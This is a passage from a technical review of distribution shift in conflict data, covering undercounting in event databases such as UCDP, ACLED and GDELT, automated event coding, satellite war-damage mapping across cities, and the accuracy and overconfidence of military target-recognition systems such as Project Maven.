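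The undercount varied over time, which matters more for forecasting trends than an undercount by a constant factor would. From July 1998 to March 1999, when international observers were in Kosovo, UCDP's best estimates covered 42% of deaths. In the months before the observers arrived and after they left, which include the NATO bombing and the worst of the killing, they covered 33%. The observers probably don't explain the difference, because coverage was lower in the part of their stay when there were more of them. A likelier reason is that so many killings in a short time overwhelmed the people reporting them. At these two rates, a tenfold rise in deaths would appear as a rise of just under eightfold, so a model trained on such data would underestimate how sharply wars escalate.

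UCDP captured the pattern of violence much better than its scale. Its best estimates have the right direction of change in all 17 months that can be compared, and its ranking of municipalities by deaths has a correlation of 0.87 with the Memory Book's ranking. Both results depend on how the analyst treats entries with imprecise dates or locations. About 42% of the deaths in the best estimates belong to events that span more than one month, and the comparison spreads these deaths evenly over the days of the event. About 45% have no precise location, and the comparison distributes them across municipalities in proportion to population.

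UCDP says that the true number of deaths is likely to be higher than its best estimate and very unlikely to be lower. This was correct for the Kosovo war as a whole, but the best estimates for most months of 1998 are too high because some of the long events include deaths that UCDP had also entered separately. A database can therefore undercount a war but overcount individual months, which is a problem for models that forecast by the month.

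### Definitions, coverage and revisions

Two databases can also differ because they count different things. ACLED recorded 6,739 civilian deaths in Mexico in 2021, whereas UCDP recorded 28. Gangs working for the cartels commit many of these killings anonymously, and UCDP counts an attack on civilians only if it can identify the perpetrator. But UCDP's total for Mexico, which includes fighting between cartels, was about twice ACLED's. In the Philippines in 2020, ACLED recorded 901 civilian deaths and UCDP 37, mainly because vigilantes in the government's drug war fall outside UCDP's definitions. Training a model on one database and testing it on the other would therefore introduce a concept shift, even within one country.

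Databases also expand to new regions. UCDP's monthly data for August 2020 covered Africa, Asia, Europe and the Middle East, but not the Americas (UCDP, 2020). Högbladh (2026), in *UCDP Candidate Events Dataset Codebook*, dates global coverage from version 20.0.10, the release for October 2020. Forecasters should enter the earlier months for Mexico as missing values, because zeros would teach a model that a large conflict broke out there that autumn.

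Growth in news coverage has a similar effect on automated databases. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (2014) reports that event counts in GDELT follow the exponential growth in news stories, while those in ICEWS, the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System, stayed roughly constant from 2001. Researchers often divide GDELT's counts by the total number of events or stories to remove this growth. But if most of the new stories come from one country, such as India, this correction will make violence elsewhere appear to decline.

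UCDP doesn't try to use the same sources every year. Högbladh explains that news agencies change their priorities and field offices, and that BBC Monitoring, which translates local news, restructured in the early 2010s. UCDP therefore adds local media and research organisations where the agencies provide too little detail. This seems reasonable, since reading the same agencies every year wouldn't keep coverage constant. The drawback is that recorded violence may rise only because UCDP found a better source.

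UCDP also adds events to past wars when truth commissions and similar bodies publish new information. Until version 20.1, its data on Bosnia missed the worst phase of the war and several well-known centres of violence. The data improved from version 21, which drew on the Bosnian Book of the Dead, a separate list of victims. Such revisions can change what a model learns. In an analysis of which Bosnian municipalities suffered the most violence, the old UCDP data and the Book of the Dead give the same result for ethnic composition but opposite results for some other variables.

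### UCDP's candidate and final data

UCDP's annual release comes too late for forecasting next month, so forecasters use its monthly candidate events for the most recent period. *From newswire to nexus* (Croicu and von der Maase, 2025) points out that even these arrive at least a few weeks after the events. UCDP publishes them before it has had time to research every case, and coders flag events where, for instance, the death toll or the group responsible is still unclear. The annual release leaves out some candidates and adds events that weren't among them.

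A model may therefore be trained on final data but forecast from candidate data. In the VIEWS competition, Hegre and colleagues had final data up to the end of 2023 but only candidate data for the first four months of 2024, the last months available for the live forecasts. If a month had 100 candidate events, and UCDP later dropped 15 of them and added 40 others, the final count would be 125. The model would then be forecasting from a count only 80% as large as the final one.

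UCDP's threshold of 25 deaths causes a subtle form of leakage, because it determines which pairs of opponents appear in the annual release but not which appear in the candidate data. Suppose 100 new pairs of opponents each have one small clash, and ten of them go on to kill 25 people in a year. The annual release contains only those ten, so a model trained on it sees every first clash lead to a larger conflict. The candidate data contain all 100 clashes, of which only 10% do. A model that counts deaths by country is affected less than one that follows pairs of opponents, because older conflicts account for most of the country-level data.

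Forecasters can measure both problems because UCDP gives each event a permanent identification number. They can compare archived candidate releases with the final data and calculate, for each country, what share of events UCDP later dropped or added. They can also train on the archived releases, so that recent months look the same in training as in use. But the archive begins in 2018, so it contains few new conflicts to learn from.

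### How software turns text into events

UCDP's coders use software to search, filter and check, but they decide what counts as an event themselves. In GDELT and ICEWS, that decision is automated. *Creating a Real-Time, Reproducible Event Dataset* (2016) describes the format shared by GDELT, ICEWS and a third database, Phoenix. Each observation in this format is one event between a source and a target.

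The older programs use dictionaries, which are long, handwritten lists of actors and verb phrases. If a sentence says that rebels attacked soldiers, the program matches "rebels" and "soldiers" to its actors and "attacked" to its verbs, and records an assault by rebels on soldiers. Figurative language can cause errors. In June 2019, ICEWS recorded 25 events in Washington in which the United States and Iran fought with artillery and tanks, when the two governments were only having a war of words. Dictionaries also go out of date. An entry for Barack Obama as head of government, correct in 2012, was wrong by 2018, and the program can't identify a militia that formed last month until someone adds it to the list.

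ConfliBERT, a fairly small language model, first learns the vocabulary of politics and conflict by predicting hidden words in a large collection of texts on those subjects. Researchers then fine-tune it on articles that people have labelled, for example as reports of a battle or as irrelevant. It can recognise an attack from a phrase that is in no coding dictionary, but what it counts as an attack depends on its labelled examples. If the labels come from UCDP, it may learn to exclude killings by unknown gunmen, which ACLED would count.

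General language models can code events without labelled examples. A researcher gives the model the codebook's definitions and an article, and asks for the date, place, actors and number of deaths. This makes it easy to change a definition or add a language, but the model may apply the everyday meaning of a word such as "riot" when the codebook defines it more narrowly. Researchers can also fine-tune these models on existing records. Work in 2025 on getting models to produce UCDP's records directly was still preliminary.

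All three kinds of software face distribution shift when they move to new material.

| What is new | What changes for the software | Main kind of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Language or news source | Wording and style of the articles | Covariate shift |
| Country | Names, local terms and the share of articles that report violence | Covariate and label shift |
| Armed group | A name that is missing from the dictionary or the training data | Covariate shift |
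| Codebook | The correct label for the same article | Concept shift |

Even a pure label shift distorts event counts. Take a program that flags 90% of the articles that report violence and 5% of those that don't. In a collection of 10,000 articles of which half report violence, it flags 4,750, which is 5% too few. In another country, only 500 of 10,000 articles report violence, and the program flags 925, which is 85% too many. If s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and q the share of articles flagged, the true share is

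(q − (1 − c)) / (s + c − 1)

For the second country, the formula gives (0.0925 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 5%, which is correct. The formula assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same as in the first country. If local idioms raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to 7%, the program flags 1,115 articles and the corrected share is 7.2%, almost 1.5 times the true figure.

Croicu and von der Maase recently tested language models on conflict data, though for forecasting rather than coding. They retrained ConfliBERT on news reports matched to UCDP's events and used it to find more articles about the same opponents. They then trained two other language models on the enlarged collection to predict whether violence between each pair of opponents would escalate. They report that these models forecast later months better than models based on conflict history did. But they tested only the 25 pairs with the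 most news coverage in the last six months of training. They say this made the test harder, yet these conflicts also had the most text to learn from, and none was new to the models. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well ConfliBERT would code events in a new country or language.

*Catching the trigger?* (Herlé, 2023) added 268 automated monthly counts of ICEWS events to 11 slow-changing variables, such as alliances, to predict military disputes between states from 1995 to 2014. The counts didn't improve predictions of whether a dispute would occur, begin or escalate. Coding errors are one possible reason, but Herlé suggests that adding up events by month may have removed the useful information.

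### Audits, several sources and models of under-reporting

The most direct way to find out whether a program works in a new country is to have people label a random sample of articles from that country. This is slow when few articles report violence. Estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points takes about 140 articles that report violence, so if 5% of articles do, someone has to read about 2,800. Many audits check only the articles that the program flagged, which is quicker but can't reveal the reports of violence it missed. Even reading every article would not reveal attacks that no journalist reported.

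Combining sources can help estimate how many events are missing. If two lists cover the same kind of event and record events independently, the total is approximately the product of their lengths divided by the number of events on both. Lists of 60 and 50 events with 30 in common imply a total of 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. If both lists depend on the same news agencies, they will tend to contain the same events, so the estimate will tend to be too low. An overlap of 40 would give an estimate of 75, even if the true total were still 100.

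UCDP and ACLED both take most of their material from news agencies, so merging them would probably give too low an estimate even if their definitions matched. The method can work well with better sources. For Kosovo, a more elaborate version that used several lists gave results that closely match the Memory Book. But no version can count events that had no chance of appearing on any list.

Researchers can also model r directly, for example as a function of phone coverage, distance from a city and the number of deaths. But the database only contains information about the product of r and the number of true events, so separating the two requires outside evidence, such as the Afghan military records, or an assumption, such as that the news reports every large attack. An r estimated in Afghanistan may not apply in Sudan, where different journalists work under different restrictions, so the correction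 can also fail under distribution shift. Restricting the data to large attacks avoids some of the bias but leaves out the small clashes that many conflicts begin with.

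## Satellite detection of war damage in new cities and wars

Satellites can photograph towns that no journalist can reach, so damage maps made from their images can fill some gaps in event databases. Aid agencies need these maps quickly, often for a city where nobody has labelled any damage yet. A model trained on labelled damage in one city then has to detect damage in another.

### From two images to a damage map

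Most supervised systems work in five steps:

1. Researchers obtain an image of the city from before the fighting and at least one from after.
2. They take building outlines from a source such as OpenStreetMap, a map made by volunteers, or divide the city into square patches.
3. They collect labels, usually from UNOSAT, whose analysts compare commercial images by eye and put a point with a severity grade on each building they judge to be damaged.
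4. They match the points to the outlines or patches and train a classifier.
5. They apply the classifier to the whole city and choose a cut-off above which a building counts as damaged.

Matching UNOSAT points to buildings takes some judgment. Risso, Goffi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Damage Assessment in Conflict Zones*, matched buildings in Mariupol to UNOSAT points within 7.5 metres of their outlines. If a building had several points, they used the most severe grade. They could label only 2,405 of 6,310 buildings this way, so civil engineers graded the rest from the images.

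The images are either optical or radar. Commercial optical images show details about half a metre across, but clouds can block the view and the images are expensive. *Unsupervised detection of building destruction during war* (Racek, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that covering the Gaza Strip once costs between $9,125 and $18,250. Sentinel-1, a European radar mission, provides free images and works through cloud and at night, but its pixels are about 10 metres wide. *Open Access Battle Damage Detection* (Ballinger, 2024) found that 26% of buildings in the 12 cities it studied were smaller than one pixel.

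### What differs between cities

| What changes | What it does to the images or labels |
|---|---|
| Building type and materials | A collapsing warehouse can strengthen the radar echo, while a collapsing house can weaken it |
| Season | Snow, wet roofs and vegetation alter an image without any damage |
| Viewing and sun angle | Tall buildings lean differently and shadows change length |
| Sensor | Resolution and the interval between images change |
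| Type of weapon | A bomb may flatten a building, while a shell may only pierce a wall that is invisible from above |
| Labelling practice | Researchers count different grades as damage |
| Share of buildings damaged | It ranges from about 0.1% in Kremenchuk to more than half in Gaza |

The sensor can change even when researchers keep using the same data source. One of the two Sentinel-1 satellites failed in December 2021, two months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the longest interval between images doubled from 6 to 12 days. A model could have misclassified the effects of this change as war damage. Dietrich and colleagues avoided the problem by using only the remaining satellite's images from before and after the invasion.

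The measured share of damage can depend more on labelling practice than on conditions on the ground. Using the same UNOSAT analysis of Aleppo in September 2016, Ballinger counted 31% of buildings as damaged, while Mueller and colleagues counted only 2.8% of their image patches. Ballinger labelled any building outline that matched a damage point, whereas Mueller and colleagues used only the grade "destroyed" and included patches of roads and parks.

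### Training and testing within one war

In their study of Syria, Mueller and colleagues trained a convolutional neural network, which learns visual patterns from small groups of neighbouring pixels. To label the dates between UNOSAT's four analyses of Aleppo, they assumed that nobody rebuilt during the war. They therefore labelled a patch destroyed in 2014 as still destroyed in 2015, and a patch intact in 2016 as intact at every earlier date. The assumption is reasonable for Aleppo during those years, but it would produce wrong labels in a city where people repair their homes between attacks.

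Mueller and colleagues trained on 70% of the patches and tested on the rest, keeping all dates for a patch on the same side of the split. The network had an AUROC of 0.84. They then added a random forest that adjusted each patch's score using the scores of nearby patches and other dates. This raised the AUROC to 0.90 and the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.11 to 0.33. Destruction clusters, so some of this improvement is real. But the network had been trained on the labels of about 70% of a test patch's neighbours, which may have inflated the result.

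With five more Syrian cities in the data, the AUROC ranged from 0.80 in Deir ez-Zor to 0.92 in Aleppo. Mueller and colleagues concluded that their method generalises well across Syria, but all six cities had supplied training patches. Ballinger describes a harder test in the 2021 journal version of the study, in which the model trained only on Aleppo. Its AUROC in Raqqa fell from 0.87 to 0.58, not far above chance, and averaged 0.7 over the other cities.

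The two Raqqa scores were obtained with and without local training data, so the difference between them shows how much the local labels helped. Some of that help probably came from training patches that neighboured the test patches. A spatially blocked test within Raqqa would show how much of the drop without local labels was due to real differences between the cities.

Dietrich and colleagues trained a random forest on radar data from Mariupol, north-west Kyiv, Rubizhne and Volnovakha, which had 75% of the labels, and tested it in 14 other parts of Ukraine, where its AUROC was 0.81. This is encouraging, but the training and test data came from the same war and sensor. The undamaged cases were also the same places as the damaged ones, observed in the year before the invasion, so the test measured whether the model could distinguish a building before it was damaged from the same building afterwards.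 It didn't measure how often the model mistakes an intact building for a damaged one during the war, which users of the map need to know.

### From natural disasters to war

There are many more labels for damage from natural disasters than for damage from war. The xBD dataset has more than 800,000 annotated buildings from 19 disasters, with images at a resolution of 0.8 metres. Risso and colleagues took four networks from the winning entry in a competition based on xBD and applied them unchanged to Mariupol, using images from July 2021 and August 2022.

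They then trained the networks further on Mariupol, dividing the city into quarters and testing on each quarter after training on the other three. The table gives the average F1 for a three-class version of the task (no damage, moderate damage, and severe damage or destruction) and a two-class version (damaged or undamaged).

| Network | Three grades, disasters only | Three grades, with Mariupol | Two grades, disasters only | Two grades, with Mariupol |
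|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 38% | 59% | 56% | 66% |
| SEResNeXt | 47% | 46% | 60% | 69% |
| SENet | 43% | 42% | 57% | 54% |
| DualPathNet | 39% | 55% | 56% | 59% |

Local training helped in five of the eight comparisons. SENet, the largest network, got slightly worse, which Risso and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. The disaster data added little once local labels were available. A ResNet trained only on Mariupol scored 56% and 65% on the two tasks, at most three points below the version also trained on xBD.

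Most of ResNet's improvement on three grades came from moderate damage, where F1 rose from 31% to 72%. Risso and colleagues' explanation is that war damage looks different from disaster damage, which is plausible. But the move to Mariupol also changed the satellite, the resolution and the people who graded the buildings, and the experiment can't separate these effects. The scores after local training also come from new parts of the same city in the same pair of images, so they don't show how well the retrained networks would do in Kharkiv or Gaza.

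A dataset with many events allows a better test, because evaluators can leave out one event at a time. *BRIGHT* (Chen et al., 2025) covers 14 natural and human-made disasters, with optical images from before each event and radar images from after it. It also tests how well models transfer to a new event with few or no labels from that event. This is the right design for a claim about new events, but 14 is a small sample, and only some of the events are human-made.

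### Comparing each place with its own past

Another approach measures how much a place normally varies from one radar image to the next and flags changes that are unusually large for that place. It does not require training a model to recognize ruins. Differences between brick and concrete matter less, because the method compares each building with its own earlier images.

Ballinger's pixel-wise t-test uses the strength of the radar echo. The reference period is typically the year before the war, with about 30 images, and the period under assessment is two months, with about five. Ślesiński, Karwowska and Lewińska (2026), in *Fusion of AlphaEarth Embeddings and Sentinel-1 Time-Series for Conflict-Related Urban Damage Mapping*, define the statistic as the absolute value of

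t = (m₂ − m₁) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where m is the mean echo, s its standard deviation and n the number of images before (1) and after (2). Suppose the echo from a roof drops by 3 units. If it normally varies with a standard deviation of 1, t is 3 / √(1/30 + 1/5) = 6.2 in absolute value. At a busy railway station with a standard deviation of 3, the same drop gives only 2.1. Ballinger calculates t separately for two flight directions and two polarisations of the radar signal, keeps the largest absolute value, and averages it over the pixels in each building outline.

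The table shows results for some of the cities. Ballinger weighted these scores by building area and chose each city's cut-off using that city's labels, so a user without labels should expect lower precision and sensitivity.

| City | Buildings damaged | AUROC | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza | 33.9% | 0.81 | 53% | 82% |
| Raqqa | 45.4% | 0.77 | 64% | 91% |
| Aleppo | 30.8% | 0.70 | 48% | 80% |
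| Mosul | 11.5% | 0.76 | 39% | 46% |
| Mariupol | 31.4% | 0.72 | 59% | 86% |
| Chernihiv | 3.3% | 0.88 | 46% | 55% |
| Kharkiv | 0.9% | 0.82 | 25% | 32% |

The score of 0.77 in Raqqa is much better than the 0.58 of the network trained on Aleppo, although the comparison is rough because the two studies used different units and damage grades. Ballinger also reports an AUROC of 0.88 for Ukraine as a whole. The average over the eight Ukrainian cities is about 0.80, so differences between heavily and lightly damaged cities probably raise the pooled figure somewhat.

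Ślesiński and colleagues compared the t-test with a trained model in seven Ukrainian cities. They combined the t-test with AlphaEarth, a model that uses 64 numbers to summarise a year of satellite and environmental data for each 10-metre pixel, and measured how much these numbers changed between 2021 and 2022.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| AlphaEarth change alone | 0.593 |
| t-test alone | 0.657 |
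| Fixed sum, 40% AlphaEarth and 60% t-test | 0.676 |
| Trained combination, tested within each city | 0.686 |
| Trained combination, tested on a city left out of training | 0.614 |

The trained combination was slightly better than the fixed sum when it had labels from the same city, but worse than the t-test alone when it didn't. Seven cities in one country are a small sample, but the result agrees with the one from Raqqa.

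Implementation details seem to matter even more. *Pixel-Wise T-Test*, the project page for Ballinger's software, gives later results that average 0.78 in the same seven cities. Ślesiński and colleagues, who took their labels from Ballinger's dataset, got 0.657. They used one satellite orbit where possible and smoothed the map, and they may not have given large buildings more weight. The gap between the two scores is larger than any difference between the methods in their table, so comparing scores from separate papers is unlikely to show which method transfers best.

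Racek and colleagues use coherence, which measures how similar two radar images are in the strength and phase of the echo. It is close to 1 for an unchanged surface and drops when a building collapses. They calculate it for each 12-day interval. For each pixel, they fit a smooth trend over time that outliers barely affect and estimate the normal variation around it. They then calculate a p-value, the probability of a drop at least as large as the observed one if nothing unusual had happened, and combine the p-values across each building's pixels.

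This method can detect destruction from a single image taken afterwards, whereas Ballinger's needs about two months of images. Its p-values are not the probability that a building is still standing, which also depends on the base rate of destruction. Racek and colleagues also found that large deviations are more common than their assumed normal distribution predicts, which makes the p-values too small.

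The method needs no labels for training, but Racek and colleagues used labels from the 2020 port explosion in Beirut to choose its settings and cut-off. Its F1 for buildings there was 0.905, but the test included only about 22 destroyed buildings, many of them large harbour structures. In the centre of Mariupol, the F1 was 0.558 with the Beirut cut-off and 0.653 with a cut-off chosen using local labels. Even a method trained without labels therefore loses accuracy when its cut-off comes from another city.

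Several changes unrelated to war can still mislead both methods:

- **Season.** Two snowy months that weaken the echo by 1 unit give the roof in the earlier example a t of 2.1, enough to pass the usual 5% test of significance. The formula treats the five snowy images as independent, although the same snow affects them all.
- **Construction and repair.** A new roof changes the radar signal much as a destroyed one does. With a fixed reference year, the time in which someone could have built something grows as the war goes on.
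- **Fields and floods.** Dietrich and colleagues' model wrongly marked farmland as damaged, which is why they kept only pixels inside building outlines.
- **A reference period with fighting in it.** Sentinel-1 began operating after the war in Syria had started, so Ballinger had no peaceful year to use for Aleppo or Raqqa. This may explain the lower scores there.

False alarms accumulate with repeated checks. In Beirut, Racek and colleagues' method wrongly flagged an average of 0.17% of buildings in each 12-day period without an explosion. If these were different buildings each time, the method would flag about 5% of the city's buildings within a year, as many as it flagged in the period of the explosion.

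### Errors on single buildings and errors in totals

Many errors on single buildings hardly affect a map of districts. Ballinger found that half of the t-test's false alarms were within 31 metres of a damaged building. Such errors would mislead a family asking about its own home, but would still direct an agency to the right neighbourhood. The t-test had an F1 of 0.52 for single buildings and 0.79 for identifying 500-by-500-metre squares with at least one damaged building.

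A total can be correct even if many of the individual classifications are wrong, because missed buildings and false alarms offset each other. They cancel exactly when

π(1 − s) = (1 − π)(1 − c)

where π is the share of buildings damaged, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, this happens when a third of the buildings are damaged, roughly the level in Rubizhne. The next table applies the same cut-off to cities of 10,000 buildings.

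| Share damaged | Damaged buildings | Correct flags | False alarms | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6,000 | 4,800 | 400 | 5,200 |
| 33.3% | 3,333 | 2,667 | 667 | 3,333 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 800 | 900 | 1,700 |
| 1% | 100 | 80 | 990 | 1,070 |

The cut-off that gives the right total in the heavily damaged city overcounts damage by a factor of almost 11 in the city with 1% damage. The overcount would probably be smaller in practice, because false alarms cluster around ruins and a lightly damaged city has fewer ruins. But even rare false alarms add up over a large area. Dietrich and colleagues estimate that more than 400,000 of Ukraine's 15 million larger buildings were damaged in the first two years of the full-scale war. A false-alarm rate of 1% would account for about 150,000 of that estimate.

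Choosing the cut-off by statistical significance, as Ballinger suggests, doesn't solve this. Kharkiv had about 920 damaged buildings and 107,000 undamaged ones. A test at the 1% level that worked as intended would wrongly flag about 1,070 buildings, more than were damaged.

The opposite error occurs when a cut-off chosen in a setting with little destruction is used in one with a lot. Racek and colleagues chose their Mariupol cut-off on samples in which about 1% of buildings were destroyed and then used it for Gaza. By the end of March 2024, their method counted 10.7% of buildings there as destroyed, while UNOSAT counted 15.4%. False alarms were negligible, at 0.02% of buildings per period before the war, so the method must have missed many destroyed buildings.

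Damage totals also depend on how damage is defined and which building map is used. *Time-series satellite remote sensing reveals gradually increasing war damage* uses deep learning to estimate that 168,170 of Gaza's 288,000 buildings, or 58%, were damaged by 2 March 2024. It estimates that 44,305 buildings, or 15% of the total, were destroyed, which is close to UNOSAT's 14% at the time. Racek and colleagues took their building outlines from OpenStreetMap, which had 172,916 buildings for the same territory, so the same percentage would represent far fewer buildings.

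Ballinger estimated the number of damaged buildings in each 500-metre square from the square's average t-value, its total number of buildings and a separate constant for each city. Together these explained 63% of the variation in the logarithm of the number of damaged buildings. But an increase of one unit in the average t-value went with about 41% more damaged buildings in Ukraine and 106% more in Gaza. Someone who used the Ukrainian relation in Gaza would therefore underestimate how steeply damage rises from the lightly hit squares to the worst ones. The constant for a new city also can't be estimated without labels from that city.

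## Battlefield recognition systems and opponents who adapt

Software that recognises tanks, missiles or ships in images has to handle the same changes of season, sensor and viewing angle as software that maps damage. It also has to handle opponents who can change how they hide.

### Why accuracy falls while confidence stays high

A classifier uses any pattern that separates the classes in its training images, including patterns that don't belong to the object. If most of the tanks in those images stood on sand, the model can come to rely partly on the sand's texture to detect tanks. That texture is missing in jungle or snow. A steeper viewing angle shows different surfaces of a vehicle, and a new sensor has its own resolution and noise. Most of these changes are covariate shifts. A tank in snow is still a tank, but the training images included few or no examples of one.

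Confidence needn't fall along with accuracy. Many classifiers calculate a score s for each class and convert the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The confidence is the largest of these probabilities. They always add up to 1 across the classes in the training data, even when the image shows something that belongs to none of those classes. The formula only compares the scores with one another, so it doesn't measure how closely the image resembles the training images.

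Suppose a model scores an image for two classes, launcher and truck, and the launcher's score is higher by 2.2. The model's confidence that the object is a launcher is then 1 / (1 + exp(−2.2)) = 90%. In a simple linear model, a new sensor whose images are twice as bright could double both scores. The difference would then be 4.4 and the confidence 99%, although the image contains no more information about the object. Testers can check that 90% confidence corresponds to 90% accuracy, but the result holds only for images from the distribution they tested.

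### The Air Force test of 2021

The best-known example of such overconfidence comes from *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a 2021 Defense One article. It reports remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, about an experimental target recognition program. The program first received data from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile at an angle. A second sensor then viewed several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the second task, while its confidence was 90%. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

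The article doesn't name the program or give the number of images. It says the program performed well under the original conditions, but not how accurate it was. It also doesn't define accuracy for an image with several missiles, where finding three out of four could count as mostly right or as wrong. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so outsiders can't tell how much of the failure was due to the angle. Air Force Times later described the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", but Defense One's article describes a test.

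Despite these gaps, the difference between 90% and 25% is informative. An operator who trusted the stated confidence would have expected one error in ten but seen about three in four.

### Project Maven in desert, jungle and snow

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 with software to find objects in drone video. Bloomberg published figures on its accuracy in 2024. According to York's (2024) account of them in *NYT*, an article for the Kyiv Independent, soldiers correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven does so about 60% of the time, and 30% in snow. Air Force Times attributes the figures to Pentagon data, but refers to "objects" instead of tanks and gives a rate below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

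Neither account gives the number of images or makes clear whether the soldiers and the software saw the same ones. They also give no figure for soldiers in snow, so some of the drop may be because tanks in snow are harder for anyone to see. If each condition had at least 50 independent images, chance would be an unlikely explanation for a fall from 60% to 30%, but 50 frames of one parked column would be far from independent.

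The definition of a correct identification matters as much as the sample. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a history of Project Maven, explained in an interview (Hendrix 2026, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*) that the project's first algorithms assessed each video frame separately, so their detections flickered on and off. An accuracy of 60% could describe a system that has a 60% chance of detecting any tank in each frame, independently of other frames, or one that detects 60% of tanks in every frame and never finds the other 40%. The first system would detect a given tank at least once in ten frames 99.99% of the time.

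The share of tanks that the software found in Ukraine also leaves out false alarms. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong, but that figure concerns precision and can't be compared with the Ukraine figure.

Manson said in a 2026 interview with The Wire China that once the algorithms had become good enough in deserts, the US military used them in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. Accuracy fell to 30% or lower. In Ukraine in 2022, Manson said, detection scores dropped to between 10% and 30%. The algorithms failed to recognise tanks and objects in snow, and they couldn't distinguish an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, which made them useless for assessing damage.

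The Maven team responded by collecting new satellite images, including some of the long Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had its suppliers retrain the algorithms. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes requests for overnight retraining. She told The Wire China that the scores started to recover but that this took time, and she didn't say how accurate the algorithms became. If the team tested the new versions on the same column, some of the improvement may be limited to those vehicles.

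Kraus reports that by May 2022 an American corps was frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine with Maven's help, up to 267 in one day. This shows that people found the system useful, but not what share of its detections were right.

All these figures describe past versions of the software. Manson gives no percentage for current work on recognising Chinese ships, but says accuracy "is not where anyone would want it to be", despite an enormous amount of data. She adds that sea spray can disrupt tracking on a boat with a single camera. She also says the Maven team found it hard to compare algorithms with people because it had no human baseline, so it is unclear where the 84% for soldiers came from. Most of the numbers come from Bloomberg or from Manson, who works there, so they are not independent evidence, but they all show accuracy falling sharply each time the setting changed.

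### Average risk and worst-case risk

Unlike snow, an opponent may change a recognition system's inputs in order to cause errors. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times, in an article on the Air Force Times website, that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. He thinks it works better in massive offensives, where troops don't conceal themselves. This is one manufacturer's estimate, without a published test, but it illustrates how the same system's performance can depend on what the other side does.

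Suppose a system finds 90% of the vehicles in the open and 30% of those under cover. In a test where half of the vehicles are under cover, it finds 60% of them all. If the opponent learns about the system and puts 90% of its vehicles under cover, the system finds 36%, although its detection rates in the open and under cover have not changed. The shift resembles the one in performative prediction, except that the people who respond to the model want it to fail.

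A normal test estimates the average risk under one distribution, R_P(f). When another party chooses the inputs, the relevant quantity is the worst-case risk,

R_worst(f) = max R_Q(f), over all Q in U

where U is the set of distributions that the opponent could bring about. In the example, the system misses 40% of vehicles on average in the test and 70% in the worst case, when all of them are under cover.

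Past performance limits the average risk through Hoeffding's inequality, as long as the cases are independent and the distribution stays the same. It limits the worst case only with a further assumption. If no kind of case becomes more than k times as common as it was under P, then

R_Q(f) ≤ k × R_P(f)

Raising the share of vehicles under cover from 50% to 90% makes k equal to 1.8. The system can then miss at most 1.8 × 40% = 72% of the vehicles, and it actually misses 64%. We can estimate R_P(f) from test data, but not k, because k depends on what the opponent does next. If the opponent introduces something that had zero probability under P, such as a vehicle nobody has photographed, no finite k exists and the bound no longer applies.

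Even a perfect test record is reassuring only if the inputs that cause errors stay as rare as they were in testing. After 3,000 independent cases without an error, a tester can be 95% confident that the error rate under P is below about 0.1%. The system may still fail every time on some rare kind of input. That kind of input will appear less than about once in a thousand cases if nobody chooses the inputs, but if an opponent can produce it at will, it may appear in all of them.

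Worst-case risk can also be too pessimistic. If U includes every conceivable input, almost any classifier has a worst-case risk of 1, so good and bad systems score about the same. Real opponents have limited time, materials and knowledge of the system, so deciding what belongs in U requires military judgement. Errors in that judgement make the resulting risk figure less reliable.

### What military evaluators recommend

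MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre funded by the US government, published *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* as guidance for the Pentagon's evaluators. In it, Brown, Curtis and Goodwin (2021) wrote that in many cases the defence community had not followed normal machine learning practice, and they recommended four kinds of test.

| Test | What the evaluator does |
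|---|---|
| Representative data | Varies targets, sensors and surroundings in proportion to how often users will meet them |
| Unseen data | Keeps the test set from the developer and replaces it if the developer has seen it |
| Small perturbations | Adds noise, blur or rotation, both at random and in the form most harmful to the model |
| Shifted data | Tests on a new sensor, a new threat or new surroundings |

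The first is difficult because nobody knows the true distribution in advance. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest reporting performance separately for subsets of the data. The Maven figures would have been far more useful with separate rates for bare ground and snow, because a commander could then have calculated the expected rate for the coming winter, as in the example of vehicles under cover.

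For the last two tests, Brown and colleagues propose robustness curves, which plot the error rate against the distance between the training and test data. They prefer a model whose error rises slowly, even if it does slightly worse on the original test set. Distance is easy to define for a rotation, where it is an angle, but much harder to define for a change from desert to snow. One measure they suggest, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, can become infinite when the new data contain inputs that were impossible under the old distribution. They also allow measures that experts design for the task, but then the shape of the curve depends partly on the experts' choices.

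Brown and colleagues recommend testing with worst-case perturbations even where an adversary is unlikely to manipulate the inputs, since these can reveal weaknesses that random noise does not. They describe the resulting curve as a lower bound on robustness. This holds only if the search finds the most harmful perturbation, and only for the kinds of perturbation that the evaluator tried. If the search finds no harmful perturbation, it may have been a poor search.

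Their guidance also asks evaluators to tell operators the conditions under which they tested a model. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) ties assurance to such conditions by defining it as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will achieve its purpose without unacceptable risks "while operating within its defined scope". The system has to be tested again when it or its conditions change. Several contributors to the framework work in the Pentagon's AI office, but it is a proposal, not a binding rule.

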